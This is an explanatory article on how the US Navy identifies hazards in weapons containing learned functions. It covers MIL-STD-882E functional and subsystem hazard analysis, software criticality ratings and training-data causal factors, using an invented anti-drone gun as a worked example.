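# Hazard identification for AI-enabled naval weapons, and how it differs from hazard analysis of explicitly programmed systems

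## How the US Navy reviews weapon safety, and what a learned function changes

In hazard identification, safety engineers list the conditions under which a weapon could kill or injure the wrong people or destroy the wrong things. In the US Navy, the programme office responsible for a weapon does this with its contractors while the weapon is being designed, and a separate board reviews the result before the weapon goes aboard a ship. The procedure is based on MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's 2012 standard practice for system safety, and on subordinate Navy instructions.

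These methods were developed for machinery and for explicitly programmed software, in which people specify the behaviour and write it as instructions. An AI-enabled weapon contains at least one learned function, whose input-output behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. Because the weapon still contains a great deal of ordinary code, safety engineers carry out one analysis of the whole weapon, in which some entries concern code and others concern a trained model.

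### Mishap, hazard and causal factor

A mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury, or loss of equipment or property, such as the fire aboard the carrier USS Oriskany on 26 October 1966. A magnesium parachute flare ignited by accident, and a panicked sailor threw it back into the flare locker instead of overboard. The fire killed 44 people and injured 138, according to *H-008-6*, a history from the Navy's historical command (Cox, 2017).

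A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, whether or not it ever does. On 14 January 1969, the hazard aboard USS Enterprise was a rocket in the hot exhaust of a badly placed aircraft starter. It would still have been a hazard if the crew had moved the starter in time. Instead, the heat set off the rocket, and the explosions that followed killed 28 people, injured 314 and destroyed 15 aircraft, by Cox's figures.

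A causal factor is a fault, error or circumstance that brings about a hazard. On 29 July 1967, an electrical surge in an F-4 fighter aboard USS Forrestal fired a Zuni rocket across a deck crowded with fuelled and armed aircraft. The surge occurred as the pilot switched from external to internal power. The Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* lists the surge as the most significant causal factor and flaws in the rocket launcher's design among the underlying issues. People also contributed. Soto, of the Navy's fuze and warheads division at China Lake, told a fuze conference in 2011 that two teams had each bypassed a safety, believing the other safety would still hold.

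Analysts distinguish the three terms because fixing one does not remove the others. A surge suppressor would have addressed one causal factor on Forrestal, but a rocket could still have launched accidentally from any other cause.

### Why the Navy has a review board

The Forrestal fire was the worst of the three. It killed 134 people, injured 161 and destroyed 21 aircraft. The Naval Safety Command puts the damage at more than $130 million, including $72 million for repairs to the ship.

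Much of the loss came from old bombs, which the ship had taken on the day before because the Navy was dropping newer ones faster than industry could make them. According to Cox, the captain considered the old bombs an extreme hazard but reluctantly accepted the risk, because throwing them overboard would have cancelled the day's mission. The deck firefighters had trained with the newer type and expected about ten minutes before a bomb in a fire became dangerous. The first old bomb exploded after one minute and 34 seconds and killed almost the entire specialist firefighting team.

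Before these fires, the official who acquired a weapon and the organisation that made it were mainly responsible for the safety of its design, and neither did much formal safety study, analysis or testing, according to *Department of the Navy Risk Management Program* (Kratovil, 1998). Its lead author headed the Navy's weapons and explosives safety office when it was written. The panel that investigated the Forrestal fire recommended a change, and in 1968 the Navy set up the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board (WSESRB). The board first met on 22 May that year to review the exploder of the Mk 48 torpedo.

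Kratovil describes how the board worked thirty years later. Its members could not be responsible for designing, producing or using the system under review. The board held about 55 formal reviews a year. Ideally, it reviewed a programme four times: early in research and development, before shipboard testing, before the Navy's technical evaluation and before its operational evaluation. The programme office supplied all the safety data and had two hours to present its case and answer questions. The board then made recommendations to the programme manager and to the official who decided whether the programme moved to its next stage. It could not stop a programme by itself, but no weapon could go to shipboard testing or to production without a review.

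An official also had to sign to accept any remaining risk. Under the 1998 rules, this was the programme manager for a serious risk and the Assistant Secretary of the Navy for Research, Development and Acquisition for a high one. The hazard analysis therefore also matters beyond the review, because a named official relies on it when accepting a risk on the Navy's behalf.

Over the years the board's scope grew from explosives and fuzes to include the whole life of a weapon, its fire control and its embedded software. In the late 1980s it set up technical review panels for subjects that need specialists. One of them, the Software System Safety Technical Review Panel, examines the analysis and testing of safety-critical software. *DON Explosives Safety*, from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the parent organisation, lists it among the current panels. A learned function is software, so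 it falls within that panel's field.

The standing organisation behind the board is the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA). NOSSA describes itself on its website as the Navy's technical authority for weapon system safety. It develops safety policy, sets requirements, assesses risks and gives the fleet technical help. It took over from the Naval Ordnance Center, where Kratovil worked. In November 2022, NAVSEA (2022) announced that it had brought NOSSA and the board into a new safety directorate, whose executive director also chairs the board.

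### The analyses, in order

A programme writes its hazard analysis in stages. *Safety in Systems Engineering Technical Review (SETR) Tutorial* (McKinlay, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) sets out which documents NOSSA expects at each design review. The tutorial follows the edition of the standard before MIL-STD-882E. Its main hazard analyses are as follows.

1. The preliminary hazard list, due at the first technical review, collects potential hazards from the record of similar and earlier systems.
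2. The preliminary hazard analysis, due when the programme settles the system's requirements, develops that list, and by then each hazard also needs a first estimate of severity and probability.
3. The functional hazard analysis (FHA), due at the review of the conceptual design, is a table of every function, what happens if it fails, and how critical it is.
4. The subsystem hazard analysis (SSHA), due at the preliminary design review, examines the hazards and causal factors within one subsystem.
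5. The system hazard analysis looks for hazards that arise when the subsystems work together.
6. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table that works forwards from each way a part can fail to the effects on the system.
7. The code-level hazard analysis examines the software itself, to a depth that depends on how critical each piece is.
8. The operating and support hazard analysis covers the people who use and maintain the weapon.

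Items 4 to 8 all belong to the preliminary design review, so in practice engineers work on them in parallel. They also build a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a mishap to the combinations of events that would cause it. Soto's checklist for fuze programmes includes both a fault tree and an independent assessment of it. The 2011 tutorial does not mention System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method for finding control actions that are unsafe in a given context, whether or not anything has failed.

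In the early analyses, engineers identify what a function is for and what happens if its output is wrong. They can do this for a trained model much as they would for a pump. In the later analyses, they examine how the function produces its output, so it matters whether a person programmed the behaviour or the model learned it in training.

### Two kinds of specification

Berzins (2021), in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, raises safety concerns about weapon systems, autonomous systems that carry weapons or sensors, and mission planning and decision aids. In a missile's seeker, the sensor that finds and follows the target, a learned function can pick the target out of a cluttered image. In target recognition, it identifies what a camera or radar has detected. It can also propose routes or pair weapons with targets in a planning tool, or rank threats for a commander in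 a battle management aid. A planning tool's wrong output can harm someone only after people make decisions based on it, while a wrong output from a seeker in flight may face no further check.

Many of these functions are classifiers. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers often build one as a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps in which each step multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up and passes the result on. Training sets the weights. Engineers gather examples with the right answer attached, and a program runs the network on them, measures the error, shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. For N examples with inputs xᵢ and correct labels yᵢ, training searches for the weights θ that make this quantity small:

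L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for example i, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong that output is. The whole expression is the training objective, and it contains no rule for telling a drone from a gull.

Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a technical report from the Naval Postgraduate School, explain why this upsets the usual way of checking software. Traditional safety techniques compare a program with a deductive specification, which states in advance how the software should behave. The specification can be extensional, giving the relation between inputs and outputs, or intensional, giving the rules or method of computation that the program must use. Verification compares the real system with the specification, while validation separately shows that the specification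 captures what stakeholders want.

For example, a software check might have to stop a gun from firing when a valid friendly signal arrives. An engineer can write that requirement in a sentence, derive test cases from it, run them, and read the code to see whether any path skips the check. If a test fails, either the code doesn't meet the requirement or the requirement was wrong, and the engineer can find out which.

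The specification of a learned function is inductive. Kroll and Berzins say it lies in the choice of a data set and of the parameters of the training objective. In the formula above, these are the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the loss ℓ, and the desired behaviour is only implicit in them. Kroll and Berzins therefore ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?"

A learned function can produce a dangerous output without malfunctioning. Suppose the loss function penalizes every wrong label equally. A network that mislabels ten waves as drones then gets the same score as one that mislabels ten friendly aircraft as drones, and training does not favor the first. If the second ends up in the weapon, the training program has worked correctly and the network computes what its weights specify, but the error comes from the objective that people chose.

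A finite data set cannot cover every condition at sea, so Kroll and Berzins expect performance in real use to fall below the estimates from laboratory or test settings. They note that a classifier built with n categories may encounter an object that fits none of them. It will then give a wrong answer unless one of the categories means "none of the above" and the method properly supports it. Even with such a category, they consider it hard to bound how often the classifier will use it correctly.

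A reviewer also learns much less from reading the code. The program that runs a neural network is short and general, and the same few routines could run a classifier of ships or of skin diseases. The network's behavior comes from its weights, often millions of numbers, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

A programme can still write testable requirements for a learned function, such as a minimum share of cases in which the classifier must label friendly aircraft correctly. Such a requirement limits how often the function may err but does not specify on which inputs, and a hazard analyst usually needs to know that. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the hazard is very different if the errors are scattered at random than if they all involve one type of helicopter seen from below.

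Kroll and Berzins describe a partial solution in which engineers set bounds on permitted behaviour and then argue that anything the function has learned within those bounds is safe. For example, a gun that physically cannot point at its own ship's mast is safe in that one respect, whatever its software has learned. They warn that such claims still rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop holding as conditions change.

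The paper also doesn't divide systems exactly into "AI" and "software". An expert system, which draws conclusions from facts and rules that people supplied, counts as AI, but its parts are all declared in advance and it is better suited to the standard kind of check. Every explicitly programmed system also embodies somebody's model of the world, which can be wrong. The paper even identifies one advantage of data-driven systems. They are harder to verify, but engineers have more to work with when validating them, because they can examine how they measured and labelled the data and can correct it, whereas the assumptions in a hand-built model tend to be hidden in design decisions. The paper finds no complete assurance argument for either sort of AI system.

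### The Navy-sponsored project of 2021

That technical report came out of a project that Berzins led, which ran through 2021 with the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division as topic sponsor. According to his summary, the team wanted to identify the hazards of AI systems, work out how analyzing them differs from hazard analysis of explicitly programmed systems, and look for mitigations. The work was needed because NOSSA has to understand how likely an unwanted event is and make a decision about the risk, but the existing standards and guidance were written for explicitly programmed software.

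The team mostly read existing work, searching the literature and reviewing earlier publications in a research seminar of faculty and students. The students also worked on case studies of how well possible mitigations work. Seven of the eight students were serving Navy or Marine Corps officers.

The team was surprised to find that a major cause of accidents with automatic control, in both aircraft and cars, was the handover to a human supervisor. The system met conditions it could not handle and gave control back to someone who had lost track of the situation. The students found Navy examples and also noticed that supervisors' manual skills decay because they seldom use them. The team recommended that supervisors practise emergency recovery while the automation runs normally, and that designers build in early warnings of unusual conditions.

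The team found no viable defence in the literature against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker crafts to make a neural network reliably give an output its developers did not intend. It reported that its own approach was better than all earlier ones, but still listed the problem as open. It also questioned the usual definition of risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, because current practice assumes that the probability stays constant. An enemy's actions are far more probable in war than in peace, and the team found no formulation of risk analysis that allowed for this change.

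Berzins's overall conclusion, dated 31 December 2021, was that the state of the art in assessing the safety of systems with AI components was "not sufficient for Navy needs". This considered judgement from people close to the problem deserves weight as a description of the methods published at the time. It is weaker evidence about what a well-funded programme could do, because the summary reports no full hazard analysis of an actual weapon with a learned function, and both the models and the methods for testing them have changed since.

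The team also believed that AI would not become trustworthy enough in the foreseeable future to control weapons fully autonomously, so people and machines would work together. Whether or not that forecast holds, this is a common design, in which a learned function proposes an action, ordinary code checks it, and a person can intervene.

### The example gun

The example gun, a small shipboard weapon for defense against drones, has that design. The gun and its numbers are invented.

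The ship's sensors report each object they detect as a contact. A trained classifier gives every contact one of four labels: hostile drone, friendly aircraft, civil craft or clutter (waves, birds and other things of no interest). A programmed check tests for a reply from a friendly transponder, a radio device that answers a coded query, and a valid reply blocks the gun from firing. If the label is "hostile drone" and no valid reply has come, the gun fires unless an operator vetoes it within eight seconds.

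The mishap under study is firing on a friendly aircraft. The hazard is the condition in which the gun treats a friendly aircraft as a target. Very different causal factors can lead to this hazard, such as a wrong label from the classifier, a transponder disabled by battle damage, or an operator busy with another contact.

For the transponder check, engineers can write down what the code should do for each kind of reply, including a late or garbled one, and test whether it does. For the classifier, they have labelled recordings and a loss function instead. Somebody has to decide whether to label a friendly drone as a friendly aircraft, and the classifier will still assign one of the four labels to an aircraft of a type missing from the recordings.

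The gun's three protections could also lead people to make the mistake that Soto described on Forrestal. The people who train the classifier may tolerate a few more errors because they expect the transponder check and the operator to catch them, while the people who write the operator's instructions may assume that a contact labeled "hostile drone" that sends no friendly reply is almost certainly a drone.

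## Listing the functions and rating how critical each one is

Once engineers have a preliminary list of hazards, they go through the weapon's functions in a functional hazard analysis (FHA). They also give each software function a number that determines how much further analysis and testing it gets. Task 208 of the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* gives the basic instructions. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities (JS-SSA), gives step-by-step instructions. According to the guide, virtually all safety review authorities expect to see an FHA.

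The tables below follow the standard's 2012 text, though GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists a Change 1 dated 27 September 2023. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence acquisition, programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons in the same safety process as all other hazards.

### From functions to consequences

Engineers first break the system into parts, or into functions if the hardware isn't settled yet, and then list what each part does. They take some functions from the written specifications and find others by examining what the components can do, because commercial parts often have functions that nobody on the programme asked for. JS-SSA also recommends listing things the system must never do, so that designers can remove the capability or block it with an interlock.

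In the example gun, the function "label each contact" comes from the specification. An engineer who considers what the classifier could do will also list "label unfamiliar aircraft", a function the gun has even if no one intended it.

For each function, the engineers then consider four ways of failing:

- The function does not happen when it should.
- It malfunctions, with a partial, degraded or unexpected result.
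- It does what it should, but out of sequence.
- It does what it should, but too early or too late.

Each failure gets its own entry because the consequences can differ. If the gun's classifier gives no label, the gun holds its fire and a drone may reach the ship. If it labels a friendly aircraft "hostile drone", the gun may shoot the aircraft down. A correct label that comes late leaves less time to stop a drone. Steps can also happen in the wrong order. If the gun acts on a label before the transponder query has gone out, no aircraft has replied yet, so friendly aircraft look the same as drones.

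Engineers then rate how bad each consequence could be, using four severity categories.

| Severity category | The failure could result in one or more of these |
|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death; permanent total disability; irreversible significant environmental impact; loss of $10 million or more |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability; injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital; reversible significant environmental impact; loss of $1 million to under $10 million |
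| 3, Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one work day; reversible moderate environmental impact; loss of $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4, Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work day; minimal environmental impact; loss under $100,000 |

Each function gets the worst severity rating among its entries, however unlikely that outcome is. The classifier is therefore rated catastrophic (category 1), since a friendly aircraft may have a crew. One death is enough for category 1, so an error that kills one pilot gets the same rating as a disaster as large as the Forrestal fire.

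A function is safety-critical if its worst consequence is catastrophic or critical, and safety-related if that consequence is marginal or negligible. Both kinds are called safety-significant. Engineers trace every safety-significant function to the software module that performs it, so they know where to start reading when they later look for causes. They can trace the classifier's function only as far as a file of weights.

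### Control in place of probability

The Department of Defense considers the usual combination of severity and probability insufficient for software, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and engineers cannot estimate it from past data. They instead assign each function a software control category (SCC) from 1 to 5, which rates how much control the software has over the hazard.

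| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls potentially safety-significant hardware, with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention by a control entity to prevent the mishap or hazard |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene; or displays information on which an operator must immediately take a predetermined action |
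| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, with redundant, independent protections for each defined hazardous condition; or produces safety-critical information for decisions, with several such protections |
| 4, Influential | Produces safety-related information that an operator uses, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap |
| 5, No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information |

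A control entity can be a human operator or another system. A higher category number means less control. This is easy to get backwards because engineers often say they are "lowering" a function's category when they mean giving it less control.

Engineers use severity and control category to look up the software criticality index (SwCI) in the table below. An index of 1 is the most critical.

| Severity | Control category 1 | Control category 2 | Control category 3 | Control category 4 | Control category 5 |
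|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Critical | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Negligible | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor, which is the minimum set of analysis and test tasks. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Each lower index number adds tasks, and at index 1 engineers must also analyse the code. If a programme doesn't complete the tasks for an index 1 function, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. For indexes 2, 3 and 4, it must record the contribution as serious, medium and low respectively. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

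The rating does not depend on how often the software is wrong. A classifier that mislabels one contact in ten gets the same index as one that mislabels one in ten million, if both control the same gun. Engineers can therefore rate a learned function before knowing its error rate, but training a more accurate model does not change the rating at this step.

### Two robots and a mission planner

Three Navy engineers, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Loren Edwards, received funding from NOSSA to examine whether the procedure still works when a function is learned. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) describes a fictional system they designed for the purpose, with its architecture, design and code based on AI research then under way at various naval commands.

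In the scenario, two identical robots each carry a package to the same person. Pickup trucks take the robots part of the way, and they walk the rest. The packages are hazardous and valuable, and the street is full of people, some with a profile similar to the recipient's. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap.

Each robot starts by following GPS waypoints from a mission planner. At a set distance from the recipient, a separate function switches navigation to a convolutional neural network, which searches colour and infrared images for the recipient's side profile and steers the robot around obstacles. The network's developers have some real images of recipients but many more synthetic ones, and the background clutter is also synthetic.

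The robots must also arrive together, because the recipient will not wait for a second package and a late robot might give its package to somebody else. Another network, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), adjusts the robots' speed and direction to coordinate their arrival. Nagy and Sivapragasam call the image recogniser a "seeker", and the scenario reads much like two missiles timed to reach one target, although they describe it as a delivery.

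The mission planner combines several older methods. Two statistical classifiers, naive Bayes and logistic regression, select a table of simulation statistics that suits the situation. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, estimates values missing from the tables. A minimax search finds the worst case and then the best response to it, and an optimization program chooses the robots and routes. This variety let the team try the analysis on very different algorithms.

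Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gaps in how the FHA identifies safety-significant functions. A function gets the same severity, control category and criticality index whether or not it is learned. For example, how the seeker recognises a face doesn't affect its ratings, because severity depends on what happens if a stranger gets the package, and control category depends on whether anything can stop the robot in time.

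This conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions in the standard, so it should apply to many systems besides the two robots. The sandbox adds little support, because the team had finished its design analysis but was still building the system, and the people who designed it also did the safety analysis. The exercise was more useful for showing that the difficulty comes after the rating. One question the team collected from NOSSA was what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code of a neural network that even its developer only partly understands.

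Devoid and Middendorf, two engineers at the safety contractor A-P-T Research, argue in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* that ordinary software safety work misses hazard sources in learned components. They propose four additional analyses, of the data, the model, the operating domain and the component's place in the larger system. The last covers what the component is for and how its results affect safety-critical functions, which is close to what an FHA already does. The other three are mostly about causes, so despite the apparent disagreement, an engineer could accept the Navy team's finding about ratings and still need all three.

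A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same input every time, so one of Devoid and Middendorf's reasons, that AI components are nondeterministic, is weak. Some AI components can give different outputs for the same input on different runs, but a classifier with fixed weights is hard to analyse because nobody knows in advance which inputs it will get wrong.

### Deciding whether a function counts as learned

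The Navy team's additions start once the FHA has identified the safety-significant functions. Engineers need to know which of these are learned, and people disagree about what counts as AI. Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore replace the label with a score, which they call the "AI Type". A function gets a point for each criterion it meets:

1. Its developers built the algorithm from approximations, such as simulations or synthetic data, instead of an equation that accurately represents the physics.
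2. They built it from a sample of the cases that exist, instead of all of them.

A function that scores 1 or 2 needs special treatment. For the first criterion, the paper suggests asking whether another developer, under the same conditions, could have produced a different set of statistics. For the second, engineers compare the size of the training set with that of the whole population. The paper gives the example of a regression line, which is a straight line or curve fitted through points on a graph. If the graph already shows every point that will ever occur, a programmer can store the points instead of fitting a line.

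The score is easy to apply to an image recogniser. Some invented borderline cases show more about where it draws the boundary.

| Function | Approximate data | Sample of cases | Score | Fitted by training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression line through 40 test firings, predicting shell speed from temperature | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Lookup table of aiming corrections, computed by simulation for selected winds and ranges | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
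| "Ignore anything slower than this", with a speed that a programmer chose from 500 recorded bird tracks | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Table giving the correct action for all 16 settings of four switches | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Neural network trained on all 16 of those settings | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The regression line counts as learned because the 40 firings are a sample. It arguably earns a second point, since another developer's 40 firings would give a slightly different line. The two criteria overlap, as the paper notes, but this doesn't matter when one point is enough. The score also doesn't measure how hard a function is to check. An engineer can plot the whole regression line on one sheet of paper and look for anything odd, which is impossible for an image recogniser with the same score.

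The lookup table gets the maximum score although it involves no training. A programmer wrote the code that reads it, and any engineer can inspect the entries. But a safety engineer could reasonably worry that the entries are only as accurate as the simulation, and that the program has to estimate values between them. The first concern is debatable if the simulation solves a well-established equation of motion very accurately, because the criterion gives no threshold for "accurately".

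Conversely, the network trained on all 16 switch settings scores 0, even though it is a learned function by any normal definition. Training does not guarantee correct answers, even on the training examples, but engineers can test all 16 possible inputs, so the score is defensible if they do. The paper's advice would be not to use a network for this function.

The score is better at detecting dependence on incomplete data than at detecting machine learning. It also flags some explicitly programmed functions, such as the bird rule, but this is tolerable in a screening test because a false alarm only means that the developers have a conversation and add a few lines to a table. The score would be much less suitable for deciding how much testing a function needs. Nagy and Sivapragasam use it mainly to start a discussion between the safety engineer and the developer.

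### Three more columns

The team adds three columns to the FHA table, one for each of its first three recommendations.

The first column records whether the function is learned. Engineers enter the score and the specific algorithm. If the algorithm is a deep network, which Nagy and Sivapragasam define as having three or more layers, the engineers also record whether there is enough training data. If there isn't enough, they ask whether the developers considered an older method that needs less data.

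The second column records whether the function needs learning. For a function built on approximations, engineers ask whether a programmer could use the same approximations in ordinary code. For one built on a sample, they ask whether the population splits into groups simple enough for written rules. In the example gun, a rule could dismiss contacts moving faster than any known drone. The classifier would then have fewer kinds of contact to handle, and engineers could test the rule in the usual way.

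The third column records whether the function must be autonomous. Engineers document how a person, or conventional hardware or software, could check the output. If no check is possible, they must document the function's limits, including its expected success rate, where the training data came from and whether there is enough of it. They also record whether an outside body will review the data and validate the success rate.

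The slides for the same presentation, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), compare a learned function to a person trained for a critical task. Both need the right training, and both can realistically be expected to succeed only most of the time, so a learned function needs something to catch its mistakes.

The criticality table gives a further reason to aim for control category 3. When the severity is catastrophic, categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1, and the team thought the full index 1 tasks were probably impossible for a learned function. Category 3 leads to index 2, which does not require code analysis. Engineers could also try to reduce the severity, but different software would not make a shell that hits an aircraft less lethal. Category 4 would give index 3, but it covers only safety-related information,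 a term the standard uses for marginal and negligible consequences. Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore recommend category 3 as the goal for any software that controls safety-significant hardware or supplies safety-critical information where the worst outcome is catastrophic. They acknowledge that this is harder for AI, because in many applications the learned function is the only component that processes the data and makes the decision.

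This is good advice as long as the change in category reflects a real change in the weapon. Adding an independent check can prevent deaths, but it does not make the network easier to understand. Index 2 still requires an analysis of the design, so NOSSA's question about what that means for a network remains. Programme staff who are short of time will also be tempted to describe an existing check as more independent than it is, because doing so immediately makes the paperwork easier.

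### Three rows for the example gun

Here are the gun's entries, with the failure that gives each function its severity.

| Function | Worst failure | Severity | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: label each contact | Labels a friendly aircraft "hostile drone", and the gun fires on it | Catastrophic | 2, or 3 if both safeguards count | 1, or 2 |
| Transponder check: block the gun when a valid reply arrives | Misses a valid reply from an aircraft that the classifier has mislabelled | Catastrophic | 2 | 1 |
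| Operator display: show the contact and the time left to veto | Freezes or shows the wrong contact, and the operator does not veto | Catastrophic | 2 | 1 |

The display belongs in category 2 because the operator has to act on it at once, and a display failure can let the mishap happen. The transponder check is also in category 2 because it controls whether the gun can fire, but the operator still has eight seconds to intervene if it fails. If the operator did not count as a safeguard, the check would move to category 1, though its index would stay the same.

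For the classifier, everything depends on the other two rows.

| Safeguards that count as independent | Classifier's control category | Classifier's index |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| One of them | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |

The first safeguard makes the ship safer but leaves the index at 1. Only the second changes the index to 2. An index of 2 requires less work, so the programme has a strong incentive to claim both safeguards.

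Such a claim would face three objections. First, the display shows the operator the classifier's own label, so a wrong label may mislead the person meant to catch it. The engineers would have to show that the operator is a real safeguard. Second, category 3 requires independent protections for each hazardous condition. If battle damage has disabled a friendly aircraft's transponder, the transponder check cannot identify the aircraft as friendly, and the operator is the only protection left. Third, category 3 requires a control entity to complete the command, whereas this gun fires if the operator does nothing. An engineer could argue that the transponder check completes the command when it finds no reply, but a careful reviewer might not accept that.

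The cautious entry for the gun as designed is therefore category 2 and index 1. The designers could make a better case for category 3 by requiring the operator to approve each shot and by adding a protection that works without a transponder, such as a programmed block on firing into the ship's own flight paths. The gun would then fail to stop some drones because the operator approved the shot too late. The FHA is not enough to decide whether the added safety is worth that loss, but it identifies the trade-off while the design is still easy to change.

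In the three added columns, the classifier scores at least 1 because its recordings are only a sample of what the ship might meet. Learning is probably needed to tell small drones from birds, though not for every contact. Full autonomy is hard to justify when there is time for an eight-second veto. The transponder check and the display both score 0, as long as the display only shows what other functions have computed. They are also index 1, but they are ordinary code, so engineers know how to do the required analysis.

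### How aviation compares

Civil aviation has a similar analysis, functional hazard *assessment*, under the guideline ARP 4761A. JS-SSA explains that the aviation version is primarily for finding hazards by examining functions, while the military version is also for finding safety-significant software and tracing it into the design. One table can serve both purposes.

Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center are less satisfied with the aviation method than the Navy engineers were with theirs. In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, they consider it adequate for conventional aircraft but see problems as aircraft become more autonomous. They propose supplementing expert judgement with operational data, formal models of the system's functions and simulations of hazardous situations. They are concerned with autonomy in general, whether or not the software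 is learned, and much of their concern is about how engineers draw up the list before rating anything.

One problem is that the list gets longer when software takes over human tasks. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot is expected to notice and avoid bad weather, and failing to do so counts as human error. If software does this job, the same failure is a design problem and needs its own row. Similarly, on an older version of the example gun, the gunner might have been responsible for recognising friendly aircraft, and that task would have appeared in the training manual instead of the FHA. Mbaye and colleagues also note that different experts often derive different functions for the same system, and that the aviation guideline has little detail on how to find them. An omitted function never gets a severity or an index, so even rigorous testing may later check the wrong requirements.

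Severity can also change with location. Losing an uncrewed aircraft over a city is much worse than losing it over empty countryside. The military procedure avoids this difficulty by rating the worst case, which works only if someone thinks of the worst place. But nearly everything attached to a weapon is then rated catastrophic, so the severity column is little help in deciding where engineers should look first.

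The most serious objection for a learned function is that a hazard can arise when nothing has failed. Mbaye and colleagues want the assessment to cover disturbances and interactions with the surroundings as well as breakdowns. The four failures in the military guide do not fit such cases well. Suppose an allied ship launches a drone of the same model that the enemy uses. The classifier labels it "hostile drone", as its training examples showed, on time and in the right order. An engineer could enter this as an "unexpected result", but would first have to think of the allied drone, and the four failures give little help with that.

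## Finding the hazards that come from data, training and surroundings

Engineers know from the functional hazard analysis (FHA) that a wrong label from the example gun's classifier could bring down a friendly aircraft. In the subsystem hazard analysis (SSHA), they look for what could cause a wrong label. If the transponder check has a fault, they can find it by reading the requirements and the code. But the classifier could give a wrong label even if its code has no fault, because of a gap in the recordings, a labeller's shortcut or a dust storm.

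Searching for these causal factors by origin helps because each origin involves different people and evidence. The engineers who collected the recordings may know what is missing from them, while a pilot is more likely to know that damaged aircraft approach a ship differently.

### Conditions missing from the training data

Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, so a condition with no examples has no effect on the weights, and one with few examples usually has very little. If one in a thousand of the gun's recordings shows a friendly helicopter hovering, the network can mislabel all of those recordings and still score well. How it labels a hovering helicopter then depends on which of the more common contacts the helicopter most resembles, and a slow, low aircraft over the water may well resemble a drone.

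Kroll and Berzins expect a model to do best on whatever makes up the largest share of its data, unless someone can argue otherwise. For example, a model trained on vehicles from Eastern Europe will do worse in East Asia, where the designs differ. If most of the photographs of a target come from overhead sensors, the model may do poorly on images taken from the ground.

Sometimes the process that produced the data removed the cases that matter. Kroll and Berzins retell the story of British bombers in the Second World War, whose returning aircraft had few hits around the engines. The statisticians realised that aircraft hit there had not come back, so the armour should go around the engines. The gun's recordings are filtered in a similar way, because they include only contacts that the radar detected and somebody saved. A drone that flew in below the radar's view left no recording. An analyst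 should therefore ask how each group of recordings came to exist, as well as what it contains.

### Labels and stand-ins

No sensor measures whether a drone is hostile, so somebody has to infer it from measurements such as shape, speed and direction. Kroll and Berzins warn that the choice of which measurements to use can introduce bias or leave a system unable to detect certain outcomes.

The gun's developers might save time by automatically labelling any recorded contact that answered the transponder query as "friendly aircraft" and having a person sort the rest. One type of allied helicopter carries a transponder that doesn't answer this query. The sorter sees a slow contact with no reply and marks it "hostile drone", and training fits the classifier to that mistake. When the ship later meets the helicopter, the transponder check gets no reply and the classifier labels it a hostile drone.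 Both protections fail on the same aircraft because the training labels depended on transponder replies, even though the two looked independent on the design drawings.

A network can also rely on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. Kroll and Berzins repeat a story, which they consider probably apocryphal, about a system built to distinguish Soviet tanks from others. Most of the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken at night, so the system could do well in the laboratory by detecting darkness. They also cite real studies that claimed to identify criminals from their faces. The photographs of "criminals" were often mugshots and the others were not, so a system could separate the two groups by pose, clothing and background.

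The gun's developers could make this mistake by recording friendly aircraft near the home port and drones at a test range. They can check for it by testing the classifier on recordings where the clue no longer matches the label, such as drones near the port, but they first have to suspect that the classifier relies on that clue.

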